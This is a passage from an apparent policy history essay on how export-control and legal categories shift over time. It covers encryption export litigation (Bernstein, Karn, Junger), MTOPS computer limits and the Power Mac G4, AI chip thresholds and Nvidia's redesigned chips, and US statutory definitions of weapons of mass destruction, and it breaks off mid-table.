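The office classified the items separately only after Bernstein sued. In June 1995 it explained that the two programs were defense articles and the two explanations were technical data, while the paper did not appear to be either. It did not tell him outright that the munitions rules didn't apply to the paper until July 1996. In the same letter, it said he could publish the explanations or teach from them, but would need a licence if he exported them to help a foreigner operate encryption software.

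Carelessness, more than policy, may explain the 1993 ruling. The government later pointed out that scholars had already published a number of articles on cryptographic theory without licences. But Bernstein had the ruling in writing, and wilfully violating the munitions rules is a serious crime, so in practice the category covered his paper until an official told him otherwise.

Philip Zimmermann faced the threat of prosecution over Pretty Good Privacy, an e-mail encryption program he had written with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him after others had spread the program abroad over the internet. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to this outcome. MIT Press had published the program's source code in a typeface designed for easy scanning, and the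 government never challenged the publication.

### What the courts decided

Karn lost first. He argued that the ban on court review of munitions designations applied only to the writing of the list, and that a judge could still decide whether a particular disk fell under it. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, called this reading "strained and unreasonable". He reasoned that if courts could review such classifications, every disappointed exporter could sue. This gave officials the last word on what the existing wording covered, and it is in those decisions that categories get reinterpreted. Karn could still bring constitutional claims, but Richey rejected those too. He held that the control was neutral about the content of speech and passed a test that the Supreme Court had developed in a case about burning draft cards.

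Patel, a federal trial judge in California, took the opposite view on the constitutional question. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. In December she ruled that requiring a licence for encryption software was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Under Supreme Court precedent on film censorship, officials who license speech must decide within a short, fixed time, speakers must have prompt access to a court, and the censor must go to court to justify a refusal. The munitions rules met none of these conditions. Officials could revoke a licence without notice whenever they thought it "otherwise advisable".

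Bernstein had also attacked several terms as too vague. "Defense article" and "technical data" were each defined in terms of the other, and Patel wrote that calling this vague "would be generous". She fixed the problem by striking technical data from the definition of "defense article". She found "export" clear enough, since putting a program on a website that foreigners can reach is a way of sending it abroad. She accepted most of the public-domain exemption because it gave concrete examples, such as bookshops and libraries.

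Patel held two exemptions for academic work void for vagueness. One covered "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and the other covered general principles commonly taught in universities. Cryptographers routinely published algorithms, but the munitions list also controlled algorithms, so a researcher couldn't tell which rule applied without asking the State Department. Striking down the exemptions alone would have removed a protection for researchers, but she had already made the technical-data rules unenforceable for encryption.

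She did not test the phrase "capability of maintaining secrecy" for vagueness, because she had already ruled against the licensing of everything under that entry. The phrase would probably have survived, since most people could tell whether a program kept information secret. The problem was that it covered so many programs.

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control of non-military encryption be transferred to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules on 30 December. Bernstein challenged those too, and in August 1997 Judge Patel found the same constitutional faults in them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997). Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and an applicant still couldn't appeal to a court. Patel could have blocked enforcement of the rules nationwide, but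 because the questions were new and important, she protected only Bernstein and people who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, by two votes to one, that encryption source code was protected speech. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote for the majority, compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government had argued that source code was different because it could make a computer do something. Fletcher replied that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove the protection given to speech, particularly when computers would soon respond to spoken commands. But she emphasised that much software is not expressive, and she did not rule on object code, the translated form that a computer runs.

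Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and only a few academics read it for its ideas. He regarded the code as a tool for building an encryption machine and the export rules as a general law about such tools. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work but should not be able to overturn the rules for everyone.

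The third case came from Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed licences. He could freely export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. Junger lost in the trial court. On appeal, *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code even though it is also functional. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It also accepted that national security could justify restricting code. Commerce had just rewritten its rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

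| Ruling | Result | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, March 1996 | The government won | The parties; an appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the transfer to Commerce |
| *Bernstein*, December 1996 | Licensing encryption software was unconstitutional | The parties; Patel replaced this ruling in August 1997 |
| *Bernstein*, August 1997 | Commerce's rules were unconstitutional too | Officials dealing with Bernstein or users of Snuffle, but the order was on hold during the appeal |
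| *Bernstein*, May 1999 | The government lost again | Nobody, once the court withdrew the opinion later that year |
| *Junger*, April 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | Federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee; the export rules stayed in force |

The appeals court withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Diffie and Landau explain that the new rules of January 2000 let the government argue that the dispute was over. So none of these lawsuits produced a lasting order against the encryption controls as a whole. Only *Junger* left a binding appeals court precedent, which established that source code is protected but not how much protection it gets.

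### From munition to dual-use item

The transfer of encryption to Commerce in 1996 changed the controls much less than the new classification suggested. Encryption stopped being a munition unless someone had designed it for military use, but the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work. The government conceded in court that the essential requirements for source code would continue, and the White House warned that it would put encryption back on the munitions list if the new controls proved inadequate.

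Commerce normally exempted software on its list that was already public or came from fundamental research, but it gave encryption software neither exemption. Its definition of "export" expressly included posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the person posting it took precautions against unauthorised transfers abroad. Printed books of source code could still be exported freely, although officials reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

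The limits on key length mattered more. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 56-bit key therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work to find as a 40-bit key.

| When | Longest key under the easier rules | Conditions | Possible keys, compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Faster approval for products using two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security | Same |
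| 1997 | 56 bits | The maker had to promise to develop key recovery | 65,536 times |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | Freer export without that promise | 65,536 times |
| Late 1998 | 64 bits | Wassenaar states agreed not to control mass-market products up to this length | About 16.8 million times |
| January 2000 | No general limit | Rules depended mainly on the product's market and the customer | Not applicable |

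The 40-bit limit suited neither users nor American eavesdroppers. In 1992 an ordinary personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, so the encryption was far too weak for personnel records. But even weak encryption would have hindered eavesdroppers if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record.

The government also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping access for itself. In 1993 it promoted Clipper, a system with 80-bit keys. Federal agencies would hold copies of the keys, and few customers wanted the system. The promise of "key recovery" in the 1997 rules had the same aim, and the government dropped it in 1998. By then many customers were asking for 128-bit keys, which took almost no extra computing to use, so the 56-bit allowance came too late to satisfy them.

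The Wassenaar limit could narrow or widen controls, depending on the country. It exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but it implied that members should control anything stronger, so countries without such controls, such as Denmark, would be expected to add them. The Clinton administration counted the agreement as a success because it expected other countries to tighten their controls.

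The rules of 14 January 2000 largely dropped key length as a test. Companies could export most "retail" products after a single review, which officials were supposed to finish in 30 days. A product counted as retail if it was sold widely and in large volume or was freely available, and was neither tailored to each customer nor designed to protect communications infrastructure. Exporters could often sell other products to foreign companies but not to foreign governments. Anyone who published source code on the web only had to notify Commerce. Officials had replaced a definition based on capability with a numerical threshold, and then replaced that threshold with tests of how a product reached the public and who bought it.

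A further change in July 2000 removed the licence requirement for encryption exports to the European Union and several other countries. The looser rules stayed in place after the attacks of September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg proposed new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but no other member of Congress joined him and he dropped the idea.

The Commerce Department still controls encryption products that use keys longer than 56 bits when the same key locks and unlocks the message, a limit that almost every modern product exceeds. Most of these products need no licence because of provisions for mass-market goods and a broad exception for encryption items. Since an amendment in March 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography. Some specialised products, such as high-capacity network equipment, can still need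 a licence for sale to foreign governments, and the munitions list still covers military and intelligence systems. Ordinary encryption therefore avoids licensing through exceptions to a wide definition, and officials could withdraw those exceptions more easily than Congress could pass a new law.

### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau, who were not neutral, provide most of the available explanation. They worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and Diffie had signed a brief supporting Bernstein. Their account fits the dates of the lawsuits and rules fairly well, though some of the motives they describe are hard to check.

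The lawsuits gave the government a strong reason to act in 1999. Fletcher's reasoning concerned source code, but she refused to rewrite the rules line by line to save the rest, so her ruling endangered the controls on finished products too. Four months later, the government announced that it would loosen the controls. According to Diffie and Landau, it feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code, and the new rules helped it avoid that risk. The lawsuits explain the special treatment of published source code well, but they don't easily explain why officials also freed retail products, since a government worried only about free speech could have exempted source code alone.

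Companies had wanted those products freed from export controls for years. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996. None had enough support to override a presidential veto. In 1999, one of the bills passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was headed for a vote by the full House when the administration announced rules with a similar effect. By acting first, the administration kept discretion that a statute would have removed. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. The bill is the best explanation for the timing, because the new rules included much of what it would have required.

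The availability of encryption products abroad mattered too, but it hadn't been enough by itself. Clinton's 1996 order expressly allowed controls on encryption even where comparable products existed abroad. Foreign competition probably mattered mainly because it strengthened American companies' complaints about the controls. It had a more direct effect in 2000. European ministers announced in June that they would end most controls among themselves and their close partners, and the United States adopted a similar policy in July. The spread of open-source software, which programmers around the world write and share, also made the controls harder to enforce, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it.

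The government's interests had also shifted. It increasingly defended the controls in public as a way to catch terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and its proposals came to suit police with court orders more than spies who monitor communications in bulk. Diffie and Landau think this weakened the intelligence agencies' support. The armed forces, meanwhile, wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build strong encryption into it. This explanation is the hardest to confirm, because agencies rarely publish their bargaining positions. But it fits the January 2000 rules, which still controlled equipment for foreign governments and national communications networks, the equipment American intelligence cared about most.

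The four pressures overlapped, and no document separates their effects. Industry pressure through Congress probably contributed most to the general loosening of encryption controls in 1999, while the lawsuits explain why published code was treated leniently. Foreign competition and the government's own changing needs made it more willing to concede on both.

### The exports nobody attempted

The letters and court opinions are good evidence of the reasons officials gave. Robinson had to explain why a disk differed from a book, and his successors had to say whether a mathematics paper was a munition. Their explanations may be incomplete, because the NSA advised on Karn's disk and the government kept much of its thinking secret. They still show how officials applied the wording to specific items.

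The same documents contain little about exports that people never attempted. Junger did not apply for a licence after Commerce classified his programs, and he told the courts that he had censored his work for fear of breaking the rules. Companies had even more reason to keep quiet. In 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that firms held back public criticism because they feared unfavourable treatment of future licence applications. So businesses that dealt with the licensing office every month mostly stayed out of court, and a student, an engineer and a law professor brought the well-known cases.

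The controls may have had their largest effect on products that did reach the market. Making separate versions for home and abroad was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Diffie and Landau conclude that the export rules therefore limited strong encryption inside the United States as well, where no law restricted its use. When a company settled for a 40-bit key to avoid a long licence application, neither it nor its customers had a refusal to challenge.

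## Computer and chip performance limits: the series of revised numbers

Limits on computer speed governed exports for much longer than limits on key length, which applied to encryption for less than a decade. Each revision set a new number on a known date, so the speed limits give an unusually good record of how a precise category changes over time. Nobody had to argue about what the limit meant, the way Karn had to argue about a disk. But it still came to cover home computers as they got faster, and officials later raised it so steeply that it exempted machines hardly anyone was selling yet.

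### What MTOPS counted

From the early 1990s until 2006, American export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating could be calculated without running the machine. The formula started with the number of calculations a processor could in principle finish each second, gave less weight to calculations on shorter numbers, and combined the results if the computer had several processors. Hoydysh (1999), a Unisys executive who testified to Congress for a coalition of computer companies, put a common server chip of the day at about 1,300 MTOPS. Two such chips together rated about 2,400, and eight rated about 9,000.

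GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a study by Congress's audit office, found that the theoretical rating, MTOPS, depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and ignored how quickly the chip could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other chips. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 had already found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

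### The limits from 1993 to 2006

Several limits applied at once, depending on the country and the buyer. In February 1994, computers of up to 260 MTOPS could generally be exported to most countries without an individual licence, according to the Federal Register (1994). GAO gives 1,500 MTOPS as the level that the next major reform replaced. That reform was *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security). It removed the word "supercomputer" from the rules and sorted countries into four tiers, with close allies in Tier 1 and embargoed states in Tier 4. The political argument was mostly about Tier 3, some fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

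| Limit for Tier 3 from | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 2,000 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Exporters needed a licence above these levels. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in about six years, equivalent to doubling every 15 months. The military limit didn't change for four years, then rose 95-fold in just over two. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase from 1993 onward.

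### The Power Mac G4

Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices, in the autumn of 1999. Hoydysh gave the 450-megahertz version a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, and an IBM home computer, the Aptiva, reached 2,130. Both exceeded the threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, which officials had chosen in 1996 with much larger machines in mind and Congress had since written into law.

Apple advertised the G4 as the first personal computer to be classed as a weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*. But the G4 was a dual-use item, not a munition, and the law did not ban its export. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), exports to military buyers in Tier 3 needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 12,300 MTOPS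 without one, but the seller had to notify Commerce before exporting anything above 2,000. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the seller needed a licence.

The ten-day notice period was short for a supercomputer sale but unworkable for a shop. Reinsch (1999), the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, testified in *High Performance Computer Export Policy* that at least one American company had decided not to market its faster PCs and laptops in Tier 3. An Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) said that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January 2000. For the G4, the notice requirement worked much like a ban, even though notices almost never led to a refusal. Of roughly 2,500 notices that Commerce had received by October 1999, 205 turned into licence applications and officials denied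 nine. The law also required Commerce to visit every exported machine above the limit, including laptops, and Reinsch complained that this took investigators away from exports that mattered.

On 1 July 1999, before the G4 went on sale, President Clinton announced that the notice level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but a 1998 statute required him to wait about six months after reporting the change to Congress. The new level took effect on 23 January 2000. Hoydysh pointed out that computer products typically had a three-month introduction cycle, and that Congress gave itself only 30 days to review exports of tanks and rockets.

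Some of the G4's excess may also have come from the formula. Its processor had a special multimedia unit that handled many short numbers at once. When Commerce abandoned MTOPS, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that counting such operations could overstate a cheap processor's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The rule does not mention the G4, but if the formula doubled its rating, a fairer figure would have been about 1,390, well under the limit.

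### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a limit is L, a typical product performs at P, and performance doubles every T years. The limit reaches ordinary products after

t = T × log₂(L/P) years,

where log₂(L/P) is the number of doublings that separate the product from the limit. To take purely illustrative numbers, if the limit is 2,000, a typical computer rates 500 and performance doubles every 18 months, two doublings remain and the limit lasts three years. A limit ten times higher lasts only about five years longer, because each further doubling of the limit adds just another 18 months.

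The result is sensitive to T, which drafters have to guess. Hoydysh said that Intel's Pentium III Xeon rose from 1,167 to 1,710 MTOPS within about six months of its launch in March 1999. At that pace, performance would double every 11 months, and the three years in the example would shrink to less than two.

Officials often set limits only slightly above the performance they expected from widely available machines. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. If performance doubled every 18 months, new machines would pass that limit about two months after the eight-processor machines arrived. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the new limit into force on 13 October. The following January, the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential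 Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) replaced it with 85,000.

The formula is based on smooth progress, but buyers could also raise performance suddenly by adding processors. On Hoydysh's figures, going from one Xeon to eight multiplied the rating by about seven, equivalent to four years of progress at the 18-month rate. Buyers could go further by linking ordinary computers into a cluster, which added only 10 to 30 percent to the computers' cost. By 2000, GAO reported, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. At the time, a single machine needed a licence for Tier 3 if it was rated above 28,000 MTOPS. The rule missed these clusters even though it had covered a much less powerful desktop computer that nobody was worried about.

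### Raising the limit too far

The quick revisions solved Apple's problem, but they also narrowed the category more than market conditions justified. In December 2001 the White House told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only Unisys was doing so. The prediction had come from the industry, whose coalition had asked for the higher limit, and Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply. The old limit was also blocking little trade. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

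According to Johnson's GAO testimony, *Export Controls* (2000), officials had repeatedly relaxed earlier limits based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not what they had sold. The manufacturers had the best information about their own plans, but they also had an obvious interest in a higher limit.

The more basic disagreement was over the limit's purpose. The law required the president to consider the military uses of the computers he was releasing from export controls, but the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the limit.

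Reinsch had a reasonable defence of this approach. American engineers had designed the weapons in the country's arsenal on computers rated below 1,000 MTOPS, so Reinsch thought other countries were no longer held back by computing power so much as by a lack of test data, software and manufacturing skill. But GAO cited a 2001 study by the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme, which found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. Both positions can be right, because a faster computer can help an experienced designer without being essential to building a bomb. However, a computer that can help design a submarine can still do so after a million people own one. When officials raised the limit because such machines had become common, they were conceding that they could not control them, without having found that they were harmless.

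Raising the number also left the United States with a higher limit than its partners. In early 2002 the other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000, so an American company could export a computer without a licence when a Japanese competitor needed one to sell the same machine. The members agreed to raise the limit to 190,000 that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) changed the American control list to match a year later.

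The measure itself took longer to replace than any of the limits. Officials and companies agreed by 2000 that MTOPS was outdated, but Commerce said in 2002 that it could not drop the measure without a change in the statute. The 2006 replacement counted only calculations on 64-bit numbers, which are the most useful in scientific work. It multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which are built to apply one operation to long rows of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which an ordinary design reached at 2.5 trillion calculations a second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. Commerce wanted to control specialised supercomputers and stop controlling clusters of off-the-shelf parts, so it built a judgement about types of machine into the formula.

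### Chips designed to fit the rule

Computer makers warned GAO in 2000 that if the government adopted a particular benchmark, designers could get around its purpose. This later happened with the controls on AI chips. In October 2022 Commerce required a licence to send China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 (624 × 8) and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

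Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, followed. Neither chip needed a licence, because the rule covered only chips that met both tests.

In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from combining many small, efficient chips that each stayed below the limit. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. They also covered the RTX 4090, a video-game graphics card with a score of about 5,300 that the link-speed test had excluded. As with the G4, the controls now covered a consumer product, this time because officials had closed a loophole. Commerce offered a lighter notification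 procedure for powerful chips not meant for data centres, but Nvidia also made a slightly slower card for China.

Nvidia's next chip for Chinese data centres, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier of the 2023 controls began for a chip of its density. The H20 was far slower at calculation than the H100, but it could move data in and out of memory faster, which helps when a trained model is answering users' questions. The limits did not measure memory speed, but in April 2025 Commerce sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or link speed.

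The government then eased its policy, agreeing that summer to license the H20 after all. In January 2026 Commerce said it would stop presuming refusal and consider applications for China case by case if the chips scored below 21,000 and had memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, fell within those limits. The 4,800 limit still determined who had to apply, so a record of the thresholds alone would miss the change that mattered most to buyers. The November 2026 rule on remote access relied even less on numbers, since its "significant volume" test for data centres requires judgement.

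A fixed limit can end up covering too much or too little. Apple did not design the G4 with the limit in mind, but ordinary progress put it over the limit, which widened the category. Nvidia knew the limits precisely and designed chips to stay outside them, which narrowed it. The usual remedies conflict, because a higher limit frees ordinary products while a lower or broader one catches redesigned ones. A limit can still work when a company designs around it. If slower links make it harder to train a large model, a customer who buys an A800 lacks some of the capability the government wanted to deny. The limit fails only to the extent that the buyer can make up the difference, for instance by using more chips.

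### The limit on model weights

In January 2025 Commerce extended numerical limits from hardware to AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The rule was designed to keep its limit from becoming obsolete. It exempted any unpublished model less powerful than the best model whose weights were public, so the effective limit would have risen whenever someone released a stronger open model. A fixed limit could have become outdated quickly. If, purely for illustration, an ordinary commercial model took 10²⁵ operations to train and that figure doubled every six months, ordinary models would reach 10²⁶ in about 20 months. A limit based on operations could also miss capable models, because better training methods produce an equally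 capable model with less computing.

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier. Neither objection concerned the number, and the rule ended before the moving exemption could be tested.

### Whether scheduled revision is a cure

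Critics of thresholds say that they replace vague rules with rules that go out of date. The usual reply is that officials can revise the number on a schedule, and the computer limits are a fair test of that reply. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months, and it raised them in early 2000, in August 2000 and in January 2001. The limits had been too broad when they covered the G4, but this did not last, and anyone could see each change and its date. Exporters of encryption had much less information when they needed a private letter to learn what the rules covered.

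A schedule helps only if the limit leaves enough room between revisions. If officials review it every R years and a change takes another D years to come into force, the limit must start at least

2^((R + D)/T)

times above ordinary products. With a review every six months, a six-month wait and an 18-month doubling time, it must start about 1.6 times higher. If performance doubles every six months instead, it must start four times higher. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why the 180-day wait mattered so much. It lengthened the gap between deciding on a number and using it, and so pushed officials to rely on manufacturers' forecasts.

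Automatic adjustment would avoid some of that delay. Sandia National Laboratory suggested tying the limit to chips that had reached mass production, as shown by sales. Other experts proposed controlling only computers fast enough to join the public list of the world's 500 most powerful. A bill discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2000 would have gone further and removed controls on anything mass-marketed or available abroad. One official objected that a sales index would have nothing to do with national security. That objection applies to all three ideas, and equally to the revisions officials made. An index keeps ordinary products out of a category without measuring whether they are dangerous.

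Revising a limit also works badly when it measures the wrong thing. Raising the MTOPS limit did nothing about clusters, and no limit on processing score would have accounted for the H20's memory. Officials also sometimes forget numbers they need to revise. In 2006 Commerce found that one provision on reviewing licence applications still used 500 MTOPS, a figure that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" while they raised the main limit. A separate limit for anti-terrorism controls stood at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985. The low figure may have been deliberate, since it covered practically every computer bound for a few hostile states. Commerce kept that limit, converting it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

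## Weapons of mass destruction: counts of definitions and prosecutions

The computer limits went out of date because each contained a number. The term "weapon of mass destruction" has the opposite problem, because official definitions rarely say how large the harm must be. The word "mass" implies a large scale, but the definition American prosecutors use most doesn't require any particular scale. One researcher has counted the definitions and another the prosecutions.

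### The UN definition and its rivals

In August 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to settle which weapons fell outside its own work, since another UN body was dealing with atomic energy. The definition covered atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other weapons listed. Most of the definition is therefore based on weapon type, and only the clause on future weapons is based on effect.

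Governments have never agreed that a new kind of weapon meets that last clause, though its wording seems to invite them to widen the category. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against new weapons of mass destruction in general. Western governments preferred to deal with particular weapons once somebody could identify them, and no general treaty followed. The UN General Assembly restated the 1948 definition in 1977. The clause has probably gone unused because no single official can apply it. Dozens of governments would have to agree that a weapon such as a laser or a computer virus is comparable to an atomic bomb, and usually some of those governments would already have the weapon. It's also possible that the clause hasn't been seriously tested, because no new weapon has yet killed on that scale.

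In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012), Seth Carus of the National Defense University found more than 50 definitions in official documents, including treaties, statutes and military doctrine, and sorted them into six families. The simplest treats the term as another name for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some governments and agencies add radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and some add high explosives as well. Another family covers only nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons that can cause mass casualties or destruction, so a single poisoned letter might not qualify. Of the two broadest families, one covers any weapon that can do harm on that scale, and the other extends to weapons of "mass effect", which can include a cyberattack that disrupts a country without killing anyone.

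Carus argued that the diplomatic meaning had nevertheless stayed stable since 1948. His survey supports this better than the figure of 50 might suggest, because many of the definitions existed at the same time, written by different offices for different purposes, rather than replacing one another. The count also gives a definition in a planning document the same weight as one under which somebody can be imprisoned for life, and it doesn't show how anybody applied either of them.

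In 1963, the year the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, the Pentagon tried and failed to exclude low-yield nuclear weapons from the term. The 1948 definition left little room for an exception because it named atomic explosive weapons without mentioning their size. Under a definition based only on effects, the Pentagon would have had a decent argument, since a very small nuclear weapon need not destroy more than a large conventional bomb.

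The Pentagon had more success with its own definition. It added high explosives in 1998 and removed them in 2009. Major Alexi Franklin's *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (2019) quotes the narrower wording, which covers only nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons that could do very great damage or kill and injure people in large numbers. It excludes the means of delivery where this can be separated from the weapon, so a missile doesn't count merely because it could carry a nuclear warhead. The Pentagon made both changes by openly amending a definition that guides military planning, and neither changed what a prosecutor could charge.

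### How a gun law came to define mass destruction

In September 1994, Congress made it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction. The offence, section 2332a of the federal criminal code, was part of a large crime law better known for its ten-year ban on making certain assault weapons. Richard Roper, a former US attorney in Texas, said in Government Executive's *How Pressure Cookers Get Classified as a WMD* (2013) that the law strengthened the federal death penalty and created several new offences, including this one.

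The original text, in the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (1994), defined the term with a list of four items:

- any "destructive device" as defined in section 921 of the same title
- poison gas
- any weapon involving a disease organism
- any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life

Poison gas, disease and radiation roughly match the UN's list, but "destructive device" does not. Section 921, which comes from a 1968 gun control law, defines the term to include explosive, incendiary and poison gas bombs, grenades and mines. It also covers rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive, and guns with barrels more than half an inch across, except sporting shotguns. A pipe bomb is an explosive bomb, so it is a destructive device and therefore a weapon of mass destruction, regardless of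 how many people it could hurt.

The 1968 definition suited its original purpose of regulating who may own weapons. It is reasonable to restrict grenades more strictly than hunting rifles without implying that a grenade could destroy a city. When Congress borrowed the definition in 1994, it kept the coverage but attached a far more serious label and a sentence of up to life in prison, or death if anyone died. There is no recorded debate on the choice. Members may have wanted pipe bombs to count, or a drafter may simply have used a definition already in the code.

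The cross-reference also brought in an exemption for guns with a bore smaller than half an inch. According to the sociologist Charles Kurzman's *Prosecuting Mass Destruction* (2019), Congress exempted these guns in 1968 because it could not otherwise have passed any gun control bill, even though small-calibre guns had just killed Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. Most semi-automatic firearms in the United States have a bore of just under a quarter of an inch. The law therefore counted a small bomb that injured one person's leg in South Carolina as a weapon of mass destruction, but not the guns used to shoot hundreds of people in Las Vegas in 2017.

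Congress has since changed the definition and the offence several times, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Year | Main changes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Replaced "poison gas" with weapons "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals; added threats, and acts by Americans abroad | Mostly wider, though attacks on people inside the US now had to affect interstate or foreign commerce |
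| 1998 | Excluded chemical weapons, which a new statute covered separately | Narrower |
| 2002 | Replaced "disease organism" with "biological agent, toxin, or vector" | Wider, since a toxin such as ricin is not an organism |
| 2004 | Removed the exclusion for chemical weapons; added attacks on private property and on foreign governments' property in the US | Wider |

Roper recalled that the Patriot Act had adjusted the definition, but the amendment history doesn't list that act. He may have been thinking of the June 2002 change, which came in a separate law. None of the amendments changed the reference to destructive devices, so a pipe bomb has counted as a weapon of mass destruction since the offence took effect.

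This makes the statute a poor example of officials stretching a category, although people often cite it as one. The first big case came seven months after the law passed, when Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck full of fertiliser and fuel. Prosecutors charged him with using a weapon of mass destruction, and courts have since applied the provision to pipe bombs. In each case the government applied the text as written, which covers more than the words in the statute's title ordinarily mean.

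Other statutes have since borrowed the definition. Section 832 makes it a crime to help a "weapons of mass destruction program" run by a foreign terrorist organisation or a state that sponsors terrorism. The U.S. Code defines such a program as any plan to develop or produce weapons covered by section 2332a. Read literally, this covers a terrorist group's grenade workshop. Each borrowing was probably convenient for the drafter, but it took the definition further from the gun law it was written for.

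### Thirty-one cases

Kurzman counted the cases that the Justice Department had prosecuted over the decade to 2019 and found 31. None involved an attack with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In most of them the explosives were fakes that undercover FBI employees had supplied. Several plots did lead to violence, and the results varied enormously:

| Attack | People hurt |
|---|---|
| Bombing in Jerusalem | 15 killed, 122 injured |
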